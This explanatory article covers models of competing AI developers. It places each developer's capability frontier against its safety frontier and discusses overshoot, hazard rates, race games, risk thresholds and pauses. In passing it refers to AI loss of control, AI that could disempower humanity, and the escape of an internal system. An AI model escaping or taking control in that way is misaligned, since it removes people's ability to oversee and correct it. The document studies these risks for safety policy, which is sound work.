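# Modelling competing AI developers by capability and safety levels

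## What does it mean to place an AI developer on a capability scale and a safety scale?

An AI developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds large AI systems. People who study the risks of these systems often compare the capability of a developer's best system with that of the most capable system it could build or release at acceptable risk. If the best system is above that level, development has gone too far, and the gap gives a rough idea of how far.

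Philosophers have drawn this comparison as a diagram, and economists have turned versions of it into equations, mostly to study competition among several developers, although the basic picture needs only one. The comparison became more relevant to policy in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing capability work so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, begin with that appeal and the obvious obstacle that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

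### One developer, two levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic. His *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) puts the power of AI systems on a single rough scale, which covers both what a system can do and its "affordances", meaning what people allow it to do. The same trained model therefore sits higher on the scale once its operators let it browse the internet or run code without supervision.

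Carlsmith then marks two points on that scale for each developer. The *capability frontier* is the most capable system the developer has developed or deployed so far. The *safety frontier*, which Carlsmith calls the "safety range", is the most capable system it can develop or deploy at an accepted level of risk. He focuses on loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them, but he notes that the model also applies to other dangers that grow with capability. He treats safety as a matter of degree, so anyone using the model can set a standard, such as a given probability of failure, and the safety frontier is then the highest capability that meets it.

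The aim is to keep the capability frontier from rising above the safety frontier. Carlsmith names three "security factors" that bear on this, each with a different role in the diagram.

*Safety progress* raises the safety frontier and makes it easier to reach a given level of capability safely. It includes research on what motivates an AI system and measures that limit the damage a misbehaving system could do, such as better defences in the outside world.

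*Risk evaluation* determines a developer's capability and safety levels and forecasts what they would be after the next step in development. It does not change either level. Its tools include tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts based on past trends, and safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a particular system is safe.

*Capability restraint* stops the capability frontier from passing the safety frontier. A company may hold back out of caution, because it has agreed to, or because a government makes it. Limits on its chips, money and staff have the same effect.

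Carlsmith compares this to an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. A heat-lamp melts the slime safely (safety progress), a weak flashlight shows where it is (risk evaluation), and the explorers have to be able to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). The comparison shows that restraint depends on risk evaluation, since explorers who can't see the slime don't know when to stop. Likewise, a developer that badly overestimates its safety frontier will go beyond it without realizing.

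### Removing an overshoot

Suppose a developer's best system has capability 100, and the most capable system it could run at the accepted level of risk has capability 95. Its *overshoot*, the capability frontier minus the safety frontier, is 5. A negative overshoot would mean that the developer could run a more capable system without exceeding the accepted risk.

Stopping all capability work keeps the overshoot from growing but does not reduce it, because the system with capability 100 still exists. The developer has three ways to bring the overshoot back to zero.

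A developer can raise its safety frontier to 100 through its own research. This takes money, skilled people and time, and the results have to apply to the existing system. A better training method that only helps the next system does not make the existing one safer.

The developer can pause until safety knowledge produced elsewhere catches up, which is how Fudenberg and Koh model a pause. Their safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g whatever the firms do, so a firm at a distance D above it has to wait for a time D/g. If the safety frontier in the illustration rises by one unit a month, the wait lasts five months. The developer must be patient enough to wait that long and must accept the risk that its existing system creates in the meantime.

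The developer can instead bring the capability frontier down to 95 by withdrawing the system. To do this, it must still control every copy, because it cannot recall a model that outsiders have downloaded or stolen. It must also be willing to lose the revenue and let down the customers who rely on the system. A partial withdrawal may be enough. Affordances count towards capability, so cutting off the system's internet access might lower its capability from 100 to 95 without deleting anything.

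If the capability frontier is defined as the most capable system so far, withdrawing a system can never lower it. For withdrawal to count, the frontier has to mean the most capable system that still exists or is still in use. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this problem by assuming that a firm's capability never falls, which rules out withdrawal.

### Two heights, measured in the same units

A safety frontier of 95 means that the developer can no longer meet the chosen standard of risk above a capability level of 95, not that the developer scores 95 for carefulness. The developer's capability and safety frontier are both measured in capability units, so one can be subtracted from the other. The model compares these two levels as they change over time.

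Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *AI for AI safety*, adds two feedback loops to the diagram. In the capability loop, AI systems help to build the next AI systems, so each rise in the capability frontier can speed up the next. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can use safely work on safety research, which raises the safety frontier and makes more capable systems safe to use. A developer stays safe if the safety loop outpaces the capability loop, or if restraint holds the capability loop back. Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for the range of capability in which AI systems can help greatly with safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. If a developer can slow down only for a limited time, he thinks this range is a promising place to do it, though he concedes that the range may be very narrow or not exist.

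One commenter on that essay asked why anyone should track the two levels separately, since they clearly influence each other, and suggested using their average and difference instead. Carlsmith replied that he finds it natural to think of risk as growing with capability and of safety work as having to keep up, though he admits this is partly a matter of taste. The economic models provide a better reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the distance between the leading capability and the safety threshold, but each firm's profits depend on its own capability and its rival's. The difference alone therefore can't explain why a firm would want to advance.

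Another type of diagram puts capability on one axis and safety on the other. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that the two should ideally improve at the same rate, along a 45° line. Its "red lines" are developments that could end in irreversible catastrophe. They lie in the lower right of the diagram, where capability far exceeds safety, and a "yellow line" gives early warning before that region. *R²AI* (2025) reuses the diagram and adds that leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, scored much higher on capability than on safety.

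Capability and safety scores are hard to compare because they have no common unit. A system that scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety falls below the 45° line, but multiplying the safety scores by 1.5 would put it above the line without making it any safer. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, avoids this problem by measuring both axes by the work put into them, in dollars or researcher-months.

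A two-axis diagram can show how much safety work each level of capability demands, which a developer's positions on two separate scales do not. If a boundary on the diagram separates safe combinations from unsafe ones, a developer's safety frontier is the capability at which its current level of safety work meets that boundary. Carlsmith's picture starts with this boundary already drawn.

### From overshoot to probability

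To convert an overshoot of 5 into a probability of disaster, modellers use a *hazard rate*, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Fudenberg and Koh set this rate to zero while the leading capability is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, the rate is positive and can grow with the overshoot.

Hazards add up over time, and the probability of having avoided disaster up to some date is

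survival probability = exp(−accumulated hazard).

If the risk of disaster is 1% each month, the probability of getting through a year is 0.99^12, or about 0.89. Dividing the year into ever shorter intervals, and the risk along with it, turns this product into the exponential. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing AI labs, uses the same example. The monthly risks add up to an accumulated hazard of 0.12, which gives a probability of disaster of about 11%. The two figures are close when the risk is low, but at 10% a month the accumulated hazard over a year is 1.2 and the probability of disaster is about 70%.

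Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with an overshoot of 5, faces a hazard of 0.2% a month for each unit of overshoot (again an invented figure). If it pauses and its safety frontier rises by one unit a month, the overshoot shrinks to 0 over five months and averages 2.5. The accumulated hazard is 0.002 × 2.5 × 5 = 0.025, which gives a chance of disaster of about 2.5%. If it instead carries on fast enough for the overshoot to grow by one unit a month, the overshoot averages 7.5 and reaches 10 after five months, and the chance of disaster over that period is about 7%.

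The pause carries a 2.5% risk because an idle developer still has its dangerous system. Gan distinguishes two kinds of danger. *State hazard* comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates each month. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. A pause ends step hazard immediately but not state hazard, which in Gan's model falls as safety knowledge grows. Fudenberg and Koh include only state hazard.

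### A second developer

A second developer changes the problem because one developer's caution does not bind the other. Each has its own capability and safety frontiers and makes its own decisions about both. As Carlsmith points out, even if one is careful and good at judging risk, the other might not be, and each may take greater risks for fear of what the other would do with a lead. They share some things, such as published safety research, but a disaster caused by either would also affect both. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading and a following developer, calculates the chance that neither has caused a catastrophe as the exponential of minus the sum of their accumulated hazards. For example, if each developer has an accumulated hazard of 0.12, the chance of disaster is about 21%. If one becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls to about 11%, and that developer can't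 lower it further by changing its own systems.

Each developer's best choice now depends on what the other does. Economists analyse such situations with the *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player would gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it may be bad for every player.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives an example with two countries that can each rush to build superintelligence or go slow. One country estimates that the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence and its rival doesn't, 60% if the rival builds it first, and perhaps 10% if neither rushes. Carlsmith doesn't assign values to the outcomes, so these are invented: extinction is worth 0, a world led by one's own country 1, a world led by the rival 0.5, and a shared order 0.75. If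 both rush, each is equally likely to build superintelligence first. Both countries use the same numbers, each believing that it is the safer builder. The table gives the expected value for the country that is choosing.

| | It goes slow | It rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival goes slow** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| **Rival rushes** | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | average of 0.50 and 0.20 = 0.35 |

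A country does better by going slow if its rival goes slow (0.675 versus 0.50), and by rushing if its rival rushes (0.35 versus 0.20). So there are two Nash equilibria, one where both go slow and one where both rush, and which one the countries end up in depends on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who will each chase a hare if they expect the others to desert.

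If going slow together still leaves a 40% risk of extinction and the other values stay the same, the top left value drops to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and rushing becomes the better choice even against a slow rival. Both countries then rush and get 0.35, although both would prefer 0.45. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people picture the AI race. With these values, rushing becomes the better choice against a slow rival once the risk under a joint slowdown passes one third, so optimists and pessimists about cooperation disagree in large part about how much safer a slowdown would make things. Carlsmith does not claim to know which game the real actors are playing, and he adds that a country that doesn't believe in the risk may rush whatever the others do.

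The size of the danger has a similar effect in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where each of two developers either always develops safely or always develops unsafely. With that game's payoffs, the only equilibrium is for both to develop unsafely when the disaster risk from doing so is below about 0.515, and for both to develop safely when that risk is above about 0.921. Between those values, either outcome can be an equilibrium.

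Labs in these games are tempted to rush because there is a benefit to finishing first. Economists represent this with a *contest*, in which several players compete for one prize and effort or speed improves a player's odds without guaranteeing a win. In Gan's model the prize is commercial leadership. A lab that reaches the final capability milestone after T months gets the weight exp(−κT), and its chance of winning is its weight divided by the sum of all the labs' weights. The number κ (kappa) sets how much early arrival matters. When κ is zero, every lab has the same chance of winning regardless of speed, and when κ is very high, the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins.

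Gan uses κ = 0.075 a month. A year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55%, compared with one third if all three are level. Gan chose this value to make the labs in the model race at a speed assumed beforehand, rather than estimating it from market data. Whatever the value, only differences in arrival time affect the odds. If every lab arrives a month earlier, each lab's chance of winning stays the same, but all of them have had a month less to learn how to make their systems safe.

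## Where is the line between safe and dangerous capability drawn?

Accepting more risk raises a developer's safety frontier. As an invented example, suppose the chance of losing control is 1% for a system of capability 95 and doubles with every five units of capability. A developer whose best system has capability 100 then has an overshoot of 5 if it accepts a 1% risk, no overshoot if it accepts 2%, and room for another five units if it accepts 4%. The system and the state of safety research are the same in each case.

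Carlsmith notes that someone who thinks the safety problems are easy might put the line very high, and someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might draw no line at all. He also leaves open what it means for a developer to be "able" to build a system safely. A company that made perfect use of current safety knowledge could probably build more capable systems safely than the same company could with its real deadlines, mistakes and internal disagreements. To avoid disaster, the line has to be based on what the company can do safely under those real conditions.

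### Choosing the accepted risk

Other dangerous industries already put numbers on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews these numbers for use in AI. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries have a middle range like this instead of a single line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Within that range, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator has to keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

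The figures proposed for AI are far higher. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, in which existential risk is capped at 1% per company per month. If three companies each used their full allowance for a year, the accumulated hazard would be 3 × 12 × 0.01 = 0.36, which gives about a 30% chance of catastrophe. The cap looks strict only compared with the group's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe within 18 months if development continues at full speed. Many people think that estimate is too high, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%.

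A numerical limit also means little unless it states the period and the dangers it covers. A limit of 1% a month is much looser than 1% a year, and a limit on one danger is looser than the same limit on all dangers together. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same.

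Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly copy their risk limits from other industries or countries. Some look at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, and a few weigh costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis, because other industries may not offer comparable benefits. This would be hard to do. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and estimated the benefits from company revenues, but revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

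### The safety that each level of capability requires

Even after someone sets the accepted level of risk, the line between safe and dangerous capability depends on how much safety work has been done. Cotton-Barratt represents this with safety tax functions, which plot the safety level S needed to avert the danger at each capability level C.

For a *once-and-done* problem, the curve flattens once someone finds a solution that is easy to reuse. Fire-resistant materials, for instance, protect large buildings as well as small ones. For an *ongoing* problem such as computer security, the curve keeps climbing, because advances in the underlying technology keep giving attackers new ways in. Most problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals but always make communication slightly less efficient, and many individual security holes can be fixed completely.

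The *safety tax* is S divided by C, where both are measured by the money spent on them. The table gives invented figures for total spending, with the tax in brackets.

| Capability spending so far | Safety needed: once-and-done | Safety needed: ongoing | Safety needed: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $0.5bn (50%) | $0.1bn (10%) | $0.01bn (1%) |
| $10bn | $5bn (50%) | $1bn (10%) | $2bn (20%) |
| $100bn | $5bn (5%) | $10bn (10%) | $50bn (50%) |
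| $1,000bn | $5bn (0.5%) | $100bn (10%) | $100bn (10%) |

Cotton-Barratt uses logarithmic axes, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, because ordinary axes would crowd the early rows into a corner. A constant tax τ means S = τC, so log S = log C + log τ. This is a 45° line, and a higher tax moves it up without changing its slope. In the last version of the graph, Cotton-Barratt puts the tax on the vertical axis, which makes these lines horizontal.

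A developer that always spends 10% as much on safety as on capability spends enough on safety at every stage of the ongoing problem. With the mixed problem, it spends more than enough when its capability spending is $1bn and just enough at $1,000bn, but too little in between. At $100bn of capability spending, it has spent $10bn on safety and needs $50bn. If straight lines on the logarithmic axes connect the figures in the mixed column, $10bn of safety work is enough for about $32bn of capability work. The developer's safety frontier is therefore about $32bn and its overshoot about $68bn, measured in capability spending. To catch up, it would have to spend another $40bn on safety and nothing more on capability.

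Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to have a peak like the one in the mixed column. Weak technology needs little safety work, so the tax starts low. At technological maturity, developers have nothing important left to discover about capability or safety, and the tax settles at a constant level, the *asymptote*. Before that, the tax also covers research into how to make the technology safe. There may be several peaks, or no peak above the asymptote if safety research finishes early.

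In Cotton-Barratt's rough ranking, the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can agree to pay. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to sustain, but one that reaches a thousand times the capability budget would take extraordinary coordination. A sudden or long peak also makes coordination harder, as does a high asymptote. Money may not be enough either, because some safety work takes a fixed amount of time or can't begin until a system of the relevant capability exists. So the developer in the example may be unable to spend its $40bn usefully within a year.

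Each level of accepted risk has its own curve, and Cotton-Barratt draws these curves together as *contours*, like the height lines on a map. A reader can pick the tax that the world seems willing to pay and see which contours it reaches. The contours usually lie close together when people understand a problem well, because extra safety then comes mostly from backups. They lie far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is. For example, if spending the $50bn in the table reduces the risk of disaster to 5%, reducing it to 1% might cost $60bn for a well-understood problem and $500bn for a poorly understood one.

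Gan's model gives such contours an exact form. It measures safety knowledge S by the protection it provides, so that a system with an unprotected hazard of h a month has an actual hazard of h × exp(−S). Keeping this below a ceiling c requires

S ≥ ln(h/c).

Halving the hazard ceiling raises the required safety level S by ln 2 (about 0.69) at every level of capability. In Gan's numerical scenario, the final system's unprotected hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety research. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, each halving takes nearly six months.

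### Risk beyond the line

Fudenberg and Koh write the hazard rate as a function of the overshoot D above the shared safety threshold:

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0,
λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

The function φ starts at zero and never falls as D grows. It is concave, so each further unit of overshoot adds no more to the hazard than the unit before. The constant λ₀ is the jump in hazard at the line. If λ₀ is zero, a tiny overshoot creates only a tiny hazard, but if it is positive, even the smallest overshoot creates a hazard of at least λ₀.

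The jump in hazard at the threshold changes how bad a small violation is. Suppose a developer stops somewhere above the threshold and waits for it to catch up, which it does at one unit a month. The table uses invented rates to compare a smooth hazard of 0.2% a month per unit of overshoot with a hazard that jumps to 0.5% a month at the threshold and stays there.

| Overshoot when the pause begins | Chance of disaster, smooth hazard | Chance of disaster, jump |
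|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 4.9% |

With the jump, crossing the line by one unit is five times as dangerous as with the smooth hazard, so a developer has more reason to stay below the line. But a developer that has already crossed has less reason to stop, because going further lengthens the wait without raising the monthly risk.

Gan assumes a different shape. The hazard is positive from the start, so there is no line until a regulator chooses a ceiling. In the model's full-speed scenario, the hazard per unit of capability grows exponentially, and three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range, which the lab covers in the last three months. Both shapes are assumptions, and the choice between them affects how safe it is to stay below the line. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stay at the threshold forever in complete safety,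 but if the hazard there were small rather than zero, the risk would add up over time.

### What a pause removes

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study this problem for technology in general. They call state hazard *state risk* and step hazard *transition risk*. Gan's equation contains both:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit × speed) × exp(−S).

A pause sets the speed to zero, which removes the step term but not the state term.

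Slowing down without pausing can increase the total hazard. For example, suppose a lab wants to gain ten units of capability, with a state hazard of 0.2% a month and a step hazard of 0.5% per unit gained (again invented). At one unit a month, the lab accumulates 0.02 of state hazard and 0.05 of step hazard, a total of 0.07. At half the speed, it takes the same ten steps but spends twice as long with dangerous systems, so the total rises to 0.09.

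A ten-month pause before development resumes also adds 0.02 to the total. The pause lowers the total overall only if safety research during it cuts the 0.07 that follows by more than 0.02, or about 29%. If the research halves the later hazards, the total falls to 0.055.

The risk added by a pause also depends on when it happens. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning adds only 0.018 to the accumulated hazard, because the first system's state hazard is about 0.002 a month. At the end of full-speed development, the state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month. A lab that first paused then would face roughly a 45% chance of catastrophe in the first month, before any benefit from new safety research.

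Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up technology often makes long-term survival more likely. In their simplest model, the risk of catastrophe in any period depends only on the level of technology and is always above zero. A world that stops at any level keeps facing the same risk, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Long-term survival is possible only if later technology brings the risk down towards zero, and faster progress then shortens the dangerous period.

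With transition risk, the answer depends on how the hazard changes with speed. If doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard, speed doesn't change the total risk incurred in reaching a given level. If the hazard more than doubles, as it might when many untested technologies arrive at once, going faster is more dangerous. When all of the risk is transitional, the safest course is a complete and permanent halt. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that risky technology already exists and conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero.

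This argument applies when all technology speeds up together, including protective technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of how it fails when protection doesn't speed up too. The hazard is proportional to the level of technology, but protective measures reduce it on a fixed schedule. If technology grows with the square root of time, the accumulated hazard never exceeds 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology grows with time to the power 1.5 and the protective schedule stays the same, the accumulated hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is certain.

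AI developers fit this example better if safety research can continue while capability stands still, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If safety research needs increasingly capable AI systems, a long halt is much less useful.

### Rules set in advance

A developer can't measure its hazard rate directly, so companies and regulators write simpler conditions in advance. Karnofsky (2024) describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose AI model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place and delay deployment if necessary.

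The capability X is a *capability threshold*. A developer whose system crosses it needs more safeguards, and with good enough safeguards the system may still be below the safety frontier. A *risk threshold* sets a maximum probability for a given severity of harm. An *outcome threshold* specifies a harmful result that a system must not cause, such as a successful attack on a power grid, without giving a probability. Adding a maximum probability turns it into a risk threshold.

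Koessler and colleagues explain how a developer can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold using a *risk model*, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm and estimates how likely each step is. Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack on a power grid. In the risk model, there is a 10% chance that a hostile group tries to use the system for such an attack, and a 10% chance that a working attack gets past the grid's defences. If the system can produce a working attack with probability p, the added risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × p, or 0.01p. This reaches the regulator's limit when p is 10%, so the capability threshold is a 10% chance of producing a working attack.

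These figures are invented, but they show that the capability threshold depends on things outside the system. If the grid's defences fail twice as often, the threshold drops to 5%. If the developer can block nine out of ten attempts to misuse the system, even a system that always produces a working attack stays within the limit.

Risk thresholds are stated in terms of what people care about. They also make dangers comparable, whereas a company that chooses its capability thresholds by feel may unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could cause great harm, and much less how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access or society may improve its defences.

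Risk thresholds depend on estimates of harm, which are hard to make reliably because there have been few incidents to learn from. A company that wants to release a system also has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions, because tests of what a system can do are more reliable than estimates of the harm it will cause. The amount of computing power used in training is even easier to measure, and the EU's AI Act uses it to pick out models for closer scrutiny. But it is an even rougher guide to danger than capability, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

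### Fixed and marginal baselines

A risk threshold can limit the total risk or only the risk that a new system adds. A developer using a *fixed baseline* compares its new system with a reference point that does not change over time, such as the world before any such systems existed. A *marginal baseline* is instead whatever is already available, including rivals' systems.

When AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the risk it adds, since an AI company isn't responsible for all cybercrime. But they point out that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, whose.

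Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster is 1%, and two developers, A and B, follow a rule that no release may add more than half a percentage point to the existing risk. A releases a system that raises the risk to 1.5%. B takes 1.5% as its starting point and releases a system that raises the risk to 2%, and A then starts from there. After five releases each, the risk is 6%, although both developers followed the rule every time. A fixed ceiling of 2% would have stopped the third release.

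The climb is faster if developers also count systems they expect their rivals to release. A may reason that B is about to add half a point anyway, count that half point in the baseline, and release a system that adds a full point. B can reason the same way about A. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

An obvious objection to a fixed line is that it restrains only the developers who keep to it. If A respects the 2% ceiling and B makes its remaining four releases anyway, the risk still reaches 4%. Even this assumes that A's absence makes a difference. If B's systems already give an attacker everything that A's would, A loses its customers without making anyone safer. When A decides whether to release, it can therefore reasonably consider how much risk its own release would add.

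A marginal baseline is a poor measure of whether the world is safe, however, and a developer can consider rivals' releases separately from its measure of risk. Koessler and colleagues list a rival's likely release among the strategic considerations that may affect a decision alongside the risk thresholds. A company that follows this approach can report that total risk is above the threshold and still argue for going ahead, whereas with a marginal baseline it would report that it had complied.

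## How are several developers represented together?

The diagram has a capability frontier and a safety frontier for each developer. Suppose three developers have the invented levels below. At full speed a developer adds one point of capability a month, and each safety frontier rises by half a point a month whatever the developers do.

| Developer | Capability frontier | Safety frontier | Overshoot | Distance behind the leader | Distance above a shared threshold of 95 |
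|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 92 | 96 | −4 | 8 | −3 |
| C | 85 | 80 | 5 | 15 | −10 |

The *overshoot* compares a developer's capability with its own safety frontier, so a developer can have a large overshoot without being advanced. C is the least capable of the three, but it is as far past its safety frontier as A. B is more capable than C but is four points below its own frontier.

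A *lead* is the distance between two developers' capability frontiers. A leads B by 8 points and B leads C by 7, so A leads C by 15. Measured in time, A's lead over B is eight months, because B needs eight months at full speed to reach A's present level. If A has been going at full speed, it was also at B's present level eight months ago. The two periods match only because all developers move at the same constant speed. If progress is accelerating, B will cover the distance faster than A did.

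The *industry frontier* is the highest capability frontier among the developers, here A's 100. Fudenberg and Koh call this the capability frontier and compare it with a *shared safety threshold* that applies to every firm. If the threshold is 95, the industry frontier is 5 points above it.

The gaps between the safety frontiers also give an idea of what developers could gain by sharing their methods. If B's methods worked equally well for C, C's safety frontier would rise from 80 to 96, and its overshoot of 5 would become a margin of 11. A's frontier would rise by only one point.

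### A pauses and B catches up

Suppose A stops adding capability. Its safety frontier has to rise by 5 points, which takes 10 months, but B matches A's capability in 8. The table shows the developers' progress if B and C both go at full speed.

| Month | A's overshoot | B's overshoot | C's overshoot | A's lead over B | Industry frontier minus shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
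| 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | −2 | 2 |

B reaches A's level in the same month that it reaches its own safety frontier, so it can catch up without exceeding the accepted risk. A can therefore lose its lead by pausing even if its rival isn't reckless. B goes past its safety frontier only if it continues at full speed after month 8. The distance between the industry frontier and the shared threshold then starts to grow again. A's pause never brings that distance to zero.

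Carlsmith uses the phrase "burning a lead" for a developer that spends its head start on safety and slows down without falling behind. A lead of G points lasts G/v months against a rival that advances by v points a month. It is therefore long enough for an overshoot of D to close at g points a month if

G/v ≥ D/g.

With v = 1 and g = 0.5, A's lead of 8 points is enough for an overshoot of 4, but A's overshoot is 5. The lead would be just enough if A's safety frontier rose by 0.625 points a month instead of 0.5.

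If A waits the full ten months anyway, it ends up two points behind B. Carlsmith calls it "dropping out of the race" when a developer slows down even though it will fall behind. A developer might do this because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will. It might also hope to ease the pressure on its rivals, or want to follow the policy it would like everyone in its position to adopt. It could also put more resources into safety research and give the results away. But whoever stays in the race still creates the risk, and in the example C's overshoot doubles while A waits. This is why Carlsmith separates what one developer can do alone from *collective* restraint, in which several slow down because of an agreement or outside pressure such as regulation.

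### What the developers have in common

So far, the three safety frontiers have been separate quantities that happen to rise at the same speed. In Carlsmith's account, they are connected, because each developer's safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint depend partly on *collective factors*.

Published safety research and better defences in the outside world can raise every developer's safety frontier. Shared tests, forecasting methods and standards for safety cases help each developer estimate its capability and safety levels. Norms, agreements and enforcement affect how far each developer is willing or able to advance its capabilities.

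Carlsmith defines a civilisation's safety progress as all the factors, individual and collective, that determine each developer's safety progress. It is therefore not another safety frontier on the diagram, and a good average across developers would not be enough if one developer were far past its own limit. Developers can strengthen these factors by publishing research, using their AI systems for work that makes everyone safer, or joining governance schemes.

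Suppose A makes a discovery worth five points of safety. If A keeps it secret, A's overshoot disappears but C's stays at 5. If A publishes it and it works equally well elsewhere, both overshoots disappear, but B's safety frontier also rises from 96 to 101, so B can now overtake A without exceeding the accepted risk.

A shared test might reveal to C, or to C's government, that C is already above its safety frontier.

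Carlsmith adds a catch-all factor, "backdrop capacity", for how well a civilisation functions in general. It covers economic growth, health and education, the quality of public debate, the trustworthiness of institutions, the ability to resolve conflicts, and virtues such as prudence. It often affects AI safety indirectly. For example, a government with competent officials is more likely to write a safety rule that works. Advanced AI might greatly improve backdrop capacity, but it could also damage it.

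### One safety threshold or several

With a shared threshold of 95, only A is too capable. If each developer has its own safety frontier, C is also in danger, and B could safely reach 96.

Fudenberg and Koh say their threshold could represent, for example, the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions. Both are largely the same for all developers. A shared threshold also makes sense when the main protection lies outside the companies. If the best defence against AI-assisted hacking is secure software, for instance, that software protects against both A's systems and C's.

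Separate safety frontiers are better when developers keep their methods secret or differ in how well they apply them. C may have read every paper A has published and still be unable to stop thieves from copying its own model. A safety frontier probably has a common part and a private part. In the example, public knowledge might let anyone reach 80 safely, with A's own methods adding 15 points, B's adding 16 and C's adding nothing.

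This choice matters when a regulator turns the diagram into a rule. Suppose the regulator forbids every developer to exceed a shared threshold that starts at 95 and rises by half a point a month. A has to pause for ten months. C can go at full speed, and after ten months it has a capability of 95 and a safety frontier of only 85. Its overshoot has doubled from 5 to 10, although C never broke the rule.

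If the regulator instead holds each developer to its own safety frontier, C has to pause for ten months too. B is allowed to reach 101 after ten months, compared with 100 under the shared threshold, which puts it ahead of A instead of level with it. The individual limits are safer in this example but harder to administer, because the regulator has to judge the quality of each company's precautions, and every company has a reason to exaggerate its own.

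A developer below its safety frontier can build its system safely, but Carlsmith notes that it may still choose an unsafe way of building it. B's safety frontier is 96, but a system below that level could still be unsafe if B skips precautions to save time.

Developers can share capability as well as safety. Gan describes an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so all labs work from the same frontier and none has a lead. For many purposes, the whole industry can then be drawn as one developer. Gan assumes that safety knowledge is shared too. If A, B and C instead shared their capability findings but kept their safety methods secret, all three would have capability 100. C's overshoot would rise from 5 to 20, and B would go from a margin of 4 to an overshoot of 4. Gan acknowledges that real releases come with a delay and that labs keep some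 of their research private.

A developer may need two capability levels, one for its public system and one for its internal system. In an extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps each new system internal for a fixed time before deploying it, and its rival cannot see the system until then. If the delay is two months, a firm that has been advancing at full speed has an internal system at 102 when its public one is at 100. A rival that looks only at the public system underestimates the firm by two points. The extension assumes that only deployed systems create risk, which is reasonable for misuse by customers but not for the theft or escape of an internal system.

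### Combining the developers' risks

Carlsmith says his model leaves out several complexities, including how different developers' risks interact. Estimating a single probability of disaster for the whole industry requires a rule for combining each developer's risk, and the formal models use different rules.

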